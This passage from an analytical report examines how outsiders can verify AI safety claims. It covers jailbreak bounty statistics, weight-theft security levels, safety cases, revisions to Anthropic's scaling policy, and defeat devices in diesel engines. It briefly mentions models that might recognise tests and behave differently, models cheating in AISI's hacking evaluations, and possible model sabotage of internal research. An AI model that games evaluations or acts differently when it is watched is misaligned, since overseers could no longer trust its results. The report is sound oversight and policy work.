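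One scoring decision shows why access to individual reports matters. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack had benefited from an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the output as harmful. Anthropic attributed the result to the surrounding software and did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but under an outcome standard the result should probably count as a failure, because the user gets the text whichever component is at fault.

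The prototype Anthropic tested refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic because the company had put robustness first, so it could not have been sold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of a system with the same basic design, tuned to refuse far fewer ordinary requests. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in it, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. A regulator would have been wrong to accept the 2025 result as evidence about the later system.

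Results also depend on how the tester defines success. Anthropic ran a public demonstration in February 2025, and after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours, someone got through all eight levels. The Decoder (2025) quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic as saying that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true, because an attacker can use a different method on each level. If a rule said only that users must not "defeat the safeguards", the developer and the regulator would be left arguing over whether getting through all eight levels was enough or only a universal jailbreak counted.

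### What a run of failed attacks can show

If testers make *n* attempts and none succeeds, they can use the same arithmetic as for sampling approval records to calculate a 95 percent upper bound on the success rate. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of success. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability that every attempt fails, equals 5 percent. This gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 attempts all fail, for example, the upper bound is about 0.1 percent.

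The formula works much less well for attacks than for approval records. One reason is that it's hard to decide what counts as an attempt. In the 2025 exercise, the 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of 1.6 percent on the success rate per person. Counting hours instead gives an upper bound of about one success per 1,600 hours. In the 2026 study, Anthropic's newest system withstood about 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of one success per 66,000 attempts.

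Counting messages produces the most impressive number, but it is the hardest to defend because one person's messages are often variations on the same idea. If the idea doesn't work, we learn much less from the hundredth variation than from the first. People are closer to independent, although they read the same forums and copy each other's methods. At the bound of 1.6 percent per person, 16 of 1,000 equally skilled and patient attackers would succeed.

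Attackers also learn, which breaks the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a safeguard always takes 30 hours to break. If a thousand testers each give up after 29 hours, they produce 29,000 hours without a success. The formula puts the rate below one success per 9,700 hours, even though every tester would have succeeded with one more hour.

The published figures suggest that this is a practical problem. Anthropic estimates that active participants in the 2025 exercise spent an average of about 26 hours each. In the 2026 study, it took 100 hours to find the single universal jailbreak that defeated one intermediate system. These were different systems, and some of the 2025 testers will have spent far longer than the average. Still, an exercise in which most people stop after a few days provides little evidence about an attacker who keeps going for months.

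Bounty testers sent another system in the 2026 study 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. If those had been independent attempts, the success rate would probably have been below one in 190,000. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result was accurate for its participants but didn't extend to better-equipped attackers.

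Earlier failed attacks stop being informative after the first success, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it. Until the developer fixes it, people who could not have found it themselves can use it with a high chance of success.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Reporting the skill, time and money a successful attack takes is usually more useful than reporting the share of attempts that succeed, because effort can be compared with the named attacker's resources. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also found vulnerabilities in every system the Institute tested. All of those systems would have failed a rule that allowed no jailbreaks, including the one that took 40 times as much effort to break.

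Outsiders have begun to make such measurements without relying on developers' own tests. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, which it had attacked under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking the models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

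This is good evidence that the two models were more secure than the others. Whether it would show compliance depends on the attacker the rule specifies. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a novice with up to $30,000, so even a perfect record below $14,000 would leave more than half of that budget untested.

Such a finding can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the problem, and users regained access on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to plan regular reassessments as well as tests before release. An outsider needs the dates and versions of each test, and a way to learn about jailbreaks found between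 tests.

### From testers' hours to real-world risk

Even a reliable estimate of the attacker's effort must still be converted into an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much additional damage an AI system causes once its safeguards have slowed attackers down.

The model begins with the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage from a successful attempt, *D*. It also needs *p*(*t*), the probability that an attacker who spends time *t* will succeed, and *f*(*t*), which describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is then

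*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across more and less patient attackers. Safeguards lower it by using up the attackers' time. If an attacker needs 40 days with an unguarded model and would lose another 60 getting past the safeguards, 100 days with the guarded model give the same chance of success as 40 days with the unguarded one. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if the developer had released no model.

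Whether a developer complies can depend on the estimated number of attackers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 attackers a year each spend 100 days trying to cause a disaster, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without AI, each attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of success, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. With the guarded model, the chance is 0.3 percent and the expected damage is $300 million. The uplift is therefore $200 million, and the developer complies if the rule allows $250 million. But if the estimate is 150 attackers, the uplift is $300 million and the developer does not comply, even though the red-teaming result is the same.

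Experts on the threat supply that estimate and most of the others. An outsider who has the inputs can change them and recalculate, and Clymer and colleagues published an interactive version of their model for this purpose. This step is unusually easy to repeat but among the hardest to get right. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They also use it to ask how quickly a developer must react. In one simulation, somebody discovers a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attackers need time to finish their projects. A developer that reliably fixes such problems within one month would therefore remain compliant. A month would be far too slow for a harm that needs only a few days of help.

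Sharma and colleagues used a simpler calculation, which they present as an illustration rather than a precise estimate. They treated a weapons project as a series of independent steps and assumed a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, based on their most successful tester. If every step required a detailed answer, an attacker would get through ten steps 0.6 percent of the time. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, since a trick that works on one question may well work on the next.

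### Theft of model weights

The same steps apply to the requirement that attackers are highly unlikely to steal a model's weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels that are widely used to specify the type of attacker. A developer reaches a level if it could probably stop the corresponding type.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one operation |
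|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The levels are outcome standards, but RAND also recommends measures for reaching each one. These include keeping the weights on fewer machines, giving fewer people access and guarding against insiders. The recommended isolation is much stricter at the top levels.

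An outsider can test the lower levels fairly directly. A developer could hire professional hackers, give them the budget and time that RAND describes, and see whether they reach the weights or a harmless stand-in file. To imitate an insider, the developer could give the testers an ordinary employee's account. The developer usually decides which systems the testers may attack, and a test that excludes the cloud provider or the office building covers only part of the route to the weights. An external reviewer would therefore need to see the terms of the test as well as its result.

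A state attacker is much harder to imitate. An intelligence agency might use software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before delivery, or bribe or threaten employees. Many of these things would be illegal for hired testers, and no developer would pay for a $1 billion trial. A government could lend its own experts, but it would probably not reveal its best methods to a company for an audit.

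There would also be too few trials to show statistically that theft is "highly unlikely". If ten realistic and independent intrusion attempts all failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would still be 26 percent.

An outsider assessing a claim of SL4 or SL5 would therefore have to rely heavily on the recommended measures. They would audit these like any prescribed safeguards, test individual parts of the defence, and then judge whether the whole defence would stop a state attacker. The outcome standard adds that final judgement, which is the hardest part for an outsider to verify. The judgement is still useful, because a reviewer considering a particular attacker may notice a route that the recommended measures leave open.

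### Safety cases

Some outcome claims are too strong for any single test to verify. To support a claim that the yearly probability of a disaster is below one in ten million from experience alone, a regulator would need about 30 million years without one. The developer instead has to combine tests, models and expert opinion, and a safety case sets out how they fit together. British regulators have used safety cases for nuclear power since 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them.

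Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the result the developer must reach, such as a risk below a threshold. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope defines the conditions under which the case holds, including who can use the model, which safeguards are running and how long the conclusion stays valid. A reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Proof that the developer followed good practice is not enough unless the case also explains why that practice makes this particular system safe.

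Clymer and colleagues apply this to misuse, in an example where the objective is that the AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk. Part of the argument is that the tests are conservative, meaning that they are more likely to overestimate the danger than underestimate it. For this to hold, the test questions must resemble what real attackers would ask, the testers must be more skilled than novices, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use, which it might not if it could recognise a test. Another part of the argument is that the developer will fix new problems within a month.

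Laying out the claims this way makes it easier to see how strongly each is supported. Evidence that the testers are competent could include their qualifications and pay, which an outsider can check. The case lists "expert assessment" as the evidence for the uplift model's assumptions and for the claim that the questions are representative. It also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards, so an argument about misuse depends partly on a claim about security that is even harder to test.

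The main criticism is that competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Two inspectors checking the same system against a rule that requires two approvals should usually reach the same verdict, but reviewers of a safety case could accept every test result and still disagree about how many attackers to expect or whether the conclusion will hold for a year. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that experts already disagree about how much assurance existing techniques provide, and expect the disagreement to grow as systems become more capable.

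They reply that developers need to write safety cases to work out what a good one looks like. In the meantime, decision-makers should not rely on these cases, and regulators may want to wait until they can state clearer expectations. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest publishing guidelines on how reviewers will judge a case, as the UK's nuclear regulator does, and turning these into precise standards where possible. They also suggest having an independent team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers can consider both arguments.

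Specialists from older industries dispute parts of this reply. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that rigid standards would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases worthwhile, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. They also think AI researchers start their safety cases too late. In aerospace, a safety case covers design decisions from the beginning, whereas many AI safety cases rely mainly on tests of a finished model. They warn that a badly done safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built.

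The proposed guidelines could narrow the disagreement, but reviewers would still lack facts such as how many people would try to misuse a model. A safety case at least lets reviewers find the claim they disagree about and look for evidence on it, instead of arguing over whether the whole system is safe. There is little evidence that this improves decisions. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work in the industries that already use them, although most practitioners there consider them effective.

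## How a checklist can be met while the risk remains

The defence contractors in the Inspector General's audits mostly failed because they had not implemented what the list required. But a company that implements everything on a list may still be box-ticking. Staff may move their effort from unlisted work to the listed items, the list may go out of date, or people may satisfy a rule's wording but lose sight of its purpose. The company may also redraw the rule's scope until its existing safeguards are enough.

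Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful case because the company has repeatedly rewritten the same commitments and published its reasons. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026. Because this is only one company's history, it can show how box-ticking arises but not how common it is.

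### The first version

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy combined a promised outcome with specific measures, although Anthropic now describes its earlier policies as having defined safety levels with "specific lists of required controls". For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not steal them without significant expense. An appendix added that Anthropic's programme against insider threats would require multi-party controls, staff computers would run only permitted software, and employees would reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them.

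The rule for releasing a model also combined the two approaches. World-class experts had to try, and fail, to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic. The rule also required keeping records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

An auditor could have checked the 30-day retention period by asking for a conversation from four weeks earlier. Much of the appendix was vaguer. Anthropic called the items in it "security themes" and promised a fuller list later. One item was segmentation, which means dividing a network so that one break-in does not expose everything. Anthropic wanted segmentation to reach "a high threshold" but did not define that threshold.

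Outsiders also had little chance to check Anthropic's compliance. Anthropic committed to external reviews of its general security, but it mentioned external audits of its full set of safety measures only in a sketch of the next level, ASL-4. Unless Anthropic reported breaking one of its precise rules, the public probably wouldn't find out.

### How a list goes out of date

After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest round of capability tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, which was meant to ensure a warning well before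 a model became dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days produced better tests, and that the new tasks measured the relevant ability better than the old ones. If so, strict compliance would have made the evaluations worse. The missing margin was a different problem. The rule requiring it was precise, but nobody knew how to follow it because Anthropic's techniques could not yet give confident predictions of that kind.

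An outsider with access to the records could have confirmed that the tests were three days late. Whether the delay improved the tests matters more for safety, but confirming that it did would have taken much more expertise.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better. In October 2024, version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic also made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The table shows how three of the original items appear in later versions.

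| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Experts fail after an expected many dozens of hours per topic | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get help consistently; no hours stated | Anthropic keeps up red-teaming and bug bounties as part of its ASL-3 protections |
| Records of use | At least 30 days | "Any necessary retention of logs" | No period stated |
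| Second person's approval for access to weights | Multi-party controls, among the security themes | On a separate web page of non-binding plans | Within the ASL-3 protections, whose specifics may change |

In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic declined to fix the number of red-teaming hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. It explained that a sensible pass mark would depend on factors such as how well it monitored use and how quickly it responded to jailbreaks. This is a good argument, because a classifier that takes 30 hours to break may be safer than one that takes 60 if the company repairs the first within a day and the second within a month. But if experts had spent only ten hours on a topic, a reviewer could have called that a shortfall under version 1.0, whereas under version 2.0 the reviewer would have had to argue that ten hours was too few.

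On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a page of planned ASL-3 safeguards that was considerably more detailed than the 2023 appendix. The safeguards included fake model weights to lure intruders and two-party authorization for access to the real ones. Anthropic labelled these "non-binding descriptions". Outsiders therefore knew more about the company's plans but had weaker grounds for complaint if it didn't follow them.

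Version 2.0 could also produce better evidence. It required Anthropic to document its measures in a Safeguards Report and argue that they met the standard, and managers had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. The company would plan audits to spot-check whether its controls were operating, and independent attacks by expert testers. Audit findings would go to management, though Anthropic promised to publish key material about its evaluations and deployments.

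A list may not have to age this badly. Thirty days of records is as useful a minimum in 2026 as it was in 2023, and a company that revises its policy every few months could revise a list in the same way. Anthropic replied that its most accurate capability tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. That argument is more convincing for tests than for basic controls such as a second person's approval.

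Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define its tests for each safety level before it trained models that reached the level below. This was another commitment that outsiders could have checked, in this case by comparing dates. The company said that dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the promise added needless complexity. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version made the thresholds more specific by adding one for help to state weapons programmes and splitting the one for automated AI research in two.

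### How a rule's scope can shrink

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Version 2.0 had counted Anthropic's own employees among the potential thieves, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Under version 2.2, the standard no longer covered anyone who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called these people "sophisticated" insiders but defined them by access rather than skill, so even a careless new engineer who could request access would count as sophisticated.

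Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify protection against the few employees who might be capable of stealing the model's weights. In its account, the weapons threat depended on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. So few employees might be capable of theft that they did not add much risk. For automated AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which can happen without theft.

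The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, but a single theft could supply a very large number of people if the thief put the file online. The exclusion is also hard to separate from the threat of criminal groups, which remained in scope, because a criminal who takes over an engineer's computer can use the engineer's access. The size of the change depends on how many employees could request access, which the footnote does not state.

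The new wording was easier to apply in one respect, because an auditor can list who has access or may request it, whereas two auditors might disagree about who is "highly sophisticated". But a tester who showed that an ordinary engineer could steal the weights would no longer have shown a breach. Outsiders also could not tell whether the security in place when Opus 4 came out would have met the standard as it stood on 13 May, though it may well have. Anthropic published the amendment and a marked-up comparison with the old text, so the public at least knew that the requirement had changed.

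The amendment did not change the headline of this outcome standard, protection against most attackers. Readers can see when a company deletes two-party approval from a list, but those who read only the main text may not notice when it narrows the set of attackers in a footnote. So a company can weaken its requirements and still meet them at least as easily under an outcome standard as under a list.

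### Where the effort went

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes from inside Anthropic how these commitments affected people's work. He is not a neutral witness. He disclosed a financial interest and a family tie in 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and argued for about a year for the February 2026 rewrite, which he led. His role in the rewrite gives him a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. His account is most persuasive where it reflects badly on Anthropic or on his own earlier advice.

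Karnofsky says that, in practice, the effort to reach ASL-3 security focused heavily on a handful of measures, above all limits on outbound data. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic may have underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that protect against a wide range of threats. He also takes responsibility for having emphasised the theft of weights in the past. Karnofsky is well placed to judge, but he doesn't give spending figures or describe an incident that resulted, so the underinvestment remains a suspicion.

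An outsider would have had trouble noticing such neglect, because the limits on outbound data are easy to test but there is no comparable test for dozens of minor weaknesses spread across a company. A reviewer who relied on the easiest controls to measure might give a high mark to a company that had neglected everything else.

A list was not to blame for this, though, because the standard at the time left the choice of measures to Anthropic. It singled out the theft of weights, and staff then concentrated on the measures that looked most promising against theft. The 2023 appendix had included routine measures such as frequent software updates, strong passwords and visitor logs. A binding list of that kind might have kept the routine work from being crowded out.

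Karnofsky adds that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed that the standard did not cover such employees, and from May 2025 it explicitly excluded them. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met this weaker requirement without the limits on outbound data. If he is right, those limits, which took so much effort, were not needed for compliance, although they may still have made theft harder.

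His account of jailbreaks is much more favourable to the policy. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak on weapons questions without a very similar policy. Researchers prioritised classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make the models resist jailbreaks. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the product, keep running costs low, handle complaints about wrongly blocked messages, decide who deserved an exemption, and get cloud partners to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership helped settle arguments that might otherwise have left the work unfinished.

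FAR.AI tried and failed to find a cheap universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is independent evidence that the protections became strong. This can't show that the policy caused the improvement, and the evidence for that is mainly Karnofsky's word. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, since moderate protection on many topics might be better than strong protection on a few.

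He concludes that a goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. Staff could see how to make jailbreaks harder, but not how to stop state-backed thieves within a couple of years, which is what people understood the next safety level to require, and he says the urgency disappeared. The company could try approaches that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon.

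### The letter and the purpose

Karnofsky also warns that staff who find a required measure unreasonable "may intensively try to meet its letter rather than its spirit". He presents this as a general danger of rigid commitments and gives no example from Anthropic.

A commitment to publish can discourage a company from meeting a checklist while leaving the risk in place. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later considered changing the classifiers or granting exemptions, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. People who wanted to weaken a safeguard had to think about defending the decision in public, even though the report didn't forbid it.

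Version 3.0, from February 2026, relied much more heavily on this effect. In an appendix, Anthropic explained that it had found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of capability, and that it would focus on the argument a developer should make about its risks. For each threshold, it now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It acknowledges a drawback: one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

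Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it turned the most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. This was more honest than describing weak safeguards as a high safety level. Under either approach, however, an outsider checking compliance could not hold the company to the demanding requirements.

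GovAI assessed what was lost in the rewrite. The old commitment to pause had increased the reputational damage Anthropic would suffer for releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and a report that admits to high risk but justifies the release will not provoke the same reaction. The rewrite made protection against theft by states, at roughly RAND's SL4, a recommendation. It also dropped Anthropic's promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. Much of what remains depends on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of its Risk Reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

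Even so, GovAI's initially negative view became more positive. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already contained an escape clause. The new Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and give its reasons for going ahead. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explained such decisions in a structured way. The current safeguards also stayed in place.

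Outsiders can easily check whether a Risk Report appears every three to six months, as the policy requires, but it is harder for them to judge whether the report is good. Karnofsky concedes that the policy "doesn't force us to make either one good", referring to the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of safety goals. He expects the pressure to make them good to come from people comparing different companies' documents. That depends on other companies publishing such documents, and on readers knowing enough to tell a frank report from a reassuring one.

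Some of the Roadmap's goals are easier to satisfy on paper than others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed two of them. It had launched "moonshot" research projects on security and produced an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company meets a goal of launching projects on the day they begin, even if they never produce anything. However, Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

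A third goal was better designed because it had a clear point of comparison. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and completed the goal in October, almost three months early. A reviewer with both sets of findings could check the result, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and marked the goal complete itself.

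GovAI suggested adding a few commitments that would be harder to satisfy only on paper, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These prescribed measures would not guarantee good work, but an outsider could check them easily, and a company that meant to neglect a goal would still have to pay for the staff.

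Later amendments made small changes to what people can check. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, which it says it was already doing. The same amendment reduced guaranteed access to the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because the company was growing and wanted to restrict some very sensitive information. As a result, fewer people can notice if the report does not match what happens at work.

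### Whether certified firms perform better

Older industries provide at least a rough test of whether firms that sign up to a standard behave better than those that do not. The results depend a good deal on whether anyone checks that the firms comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies adopted codes of environmental and safety practice. They used official data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without doing much to follow the codes.

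Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found the opposite for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires firms to pass an outside audit to be certified. Among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to seek certification.

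Outside auditing could explain the difference, but the programmes also differed in members, period and content, and neither study was an experiment. ISO 14001 is also mainly procedural. It requires a system for managing environmental effects but does not set a level of emissions. The ISO 14001 study therefore provides some evidence that audited procedures can work, but less evidence about lists of technical controls.

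Payment-card security is closer to the AI case. Businesses that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a detailed list of controls. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* stated that in ten years of investigating breaches, the company's investigators had not found a single business that was fully compliant when it was breached. The report also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment.

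If compliance made no difference to the chance of a breach, and a bit under 30 percent of companies are compliant at any one time, then a similar share of the breached companies should have been compliant. Verizon found none. This looks like good evidence that the controls work, but investigators who arrive after a theft know that something went wrong and search until they find it, while nobody examines the companies that escaped as closely. Verizon also sells compliance assessments, so it benefits if customers believe in them.

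The American retailer Target passed its assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, attackers who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login began taking card details from Target's tills, eventually collecting about 40 million. Defenders of the standard can argue that Target must have fallen out of compliance by then. That may be true, but the certificate still did little for Target's customers, and if every breach counts as proof of non-compliance, no breach could ever show that the checklist was inadequate.

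### When the argument becomes the paperwork

Safety cases can also turn into box-ticking, as the crash of a British military aircraft showed, even though critics of checklists often recommend them as an alternative.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a few years earlier to find dangers of this kind.

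In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and that producing it had become essentially a paperwork exercise. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard around the hot pipe was among them. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, endorsed the work when, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, it clearly should not have.

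Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and, where possible, written in-house. His findings are evidence that safety cases can invite box-ticking as lists do, since engineers who were free to argue from the evidence still filled in forms. They also suggest a use for a modest checklist. Judging whether the Nimrod was safe required expertise in fuel systems and fire, but anyone could have seen that the safety case was unfinished by counting the open hazards.

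## How an outcome test can be passed while the risk remains

A developer under an outcome standard usually has to pass a test, and it can pass without achieving the outcome the test is meant to measure. AI developers often design the test themselves, run it, interpret the results and decide what to publish. Choices at each step can bias the findings, even if everyone involved is honest.

A test's design determines how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. For example, they usually cap the computing power a model may spend on a task. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that raising those caps changes how capable a model appears to be. A developer with a small testing budget may therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. AISI also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a score obtained by cheating may have little to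 do with the skill being tested.

Interpreting the results also takes judgement. Anthropic, for example, attributed an apparent universal jailbreak to the surrounding software and did not count it against its classifiers. Finally, the developer chooses which results to report. If a safeguard has a 50 percent chance of surviving any one round of attacks, a developer that runs three independent rounds has an 88 percent chance of seeing it survive at least one. A reader who sees only that round will think the safeguard is much stronger than it is.

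### Diesel engines that passed the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much pollution an engine may emit and lets the manufacturer decide how to comply. In the 1990s, heavy-duty truck engines passed a laboratory test that averaged their emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force). But after a truck had spent some time on the road, its computer allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engine more responsive, as The Regulatory Review describes. This also saved fuel, but it increased emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

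According to EPA, the manufacturers sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times as much nitrogen oxide as they should have. In October 1998 seven companies, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to a settlement costing them more than $1 billion. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) called the $83.4 million civil penalty the largest in environmental enforcement history. The seven companies had 95 percent of the American market, according to *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Janet Reno on DOJ, EPA Settlement* (1998), so a regulator who compared one company's engines with its rivals' would probably have noticed little difference.

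CBS News' *Diesel Engine Makers To Pay $1B* reported an estimate that the engines emitted an extra 1.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides in 1998 alone, as much as 65 million cars would. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths. The companies disputed that they had installed "defeat devices", which turn down an engine's emission controls outside the test, and they settled before a court could decide.

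Volkswagen did much the same for nearly seven years before its deception was exposed in 2015. Its diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution on the road. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed series of speeds. The wheels turn but the steering wheel barely moves, which is rare in ordinary driving. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect tests. When it detected one, it ran the emission controls in full.

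EPA could have repeated the laboratory test many times and obtained the same good result. Regulators found the problem only because a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road. They had less excuse for missing it than in the 1990s, because they had already learned from the truck case how a manufacturer could pass the laboratory test with vehicles that polluted more on the road.

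Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studied both cases, concludes that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". He thinks governments should keep such rules, but he wants regulators to continue looking for ways firms might get around the tests. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), he and Nash argue that the rules' main attraction, the freedom they give firms, is also a weakness, because a firm can use that freedom to find a cheaper way to pass the test instead of a cheaper way to cut pollution.

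A test can also miss a risk when nobody is trying to get around it. American carmakers once tested airbags with crash dummies the size of an average man. The airbags met the standard and protected many people, but they killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

### The gap between laboratory and road

Volkswagen broke an explicit ban on defeat devices, but a test can lose much of its value without such a blatant violation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) measured this effect in European fuel-consumption figures, which are equivalent to carbon dioxide figures.

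Europe had used the same laboratory test for years, mainly to inform car buyers. In 2007 the European Union announced binding carbon emission limits based on the test, and several countries began to tax cars according to its results. Carmakers now had much more to gain from a low emissions result.

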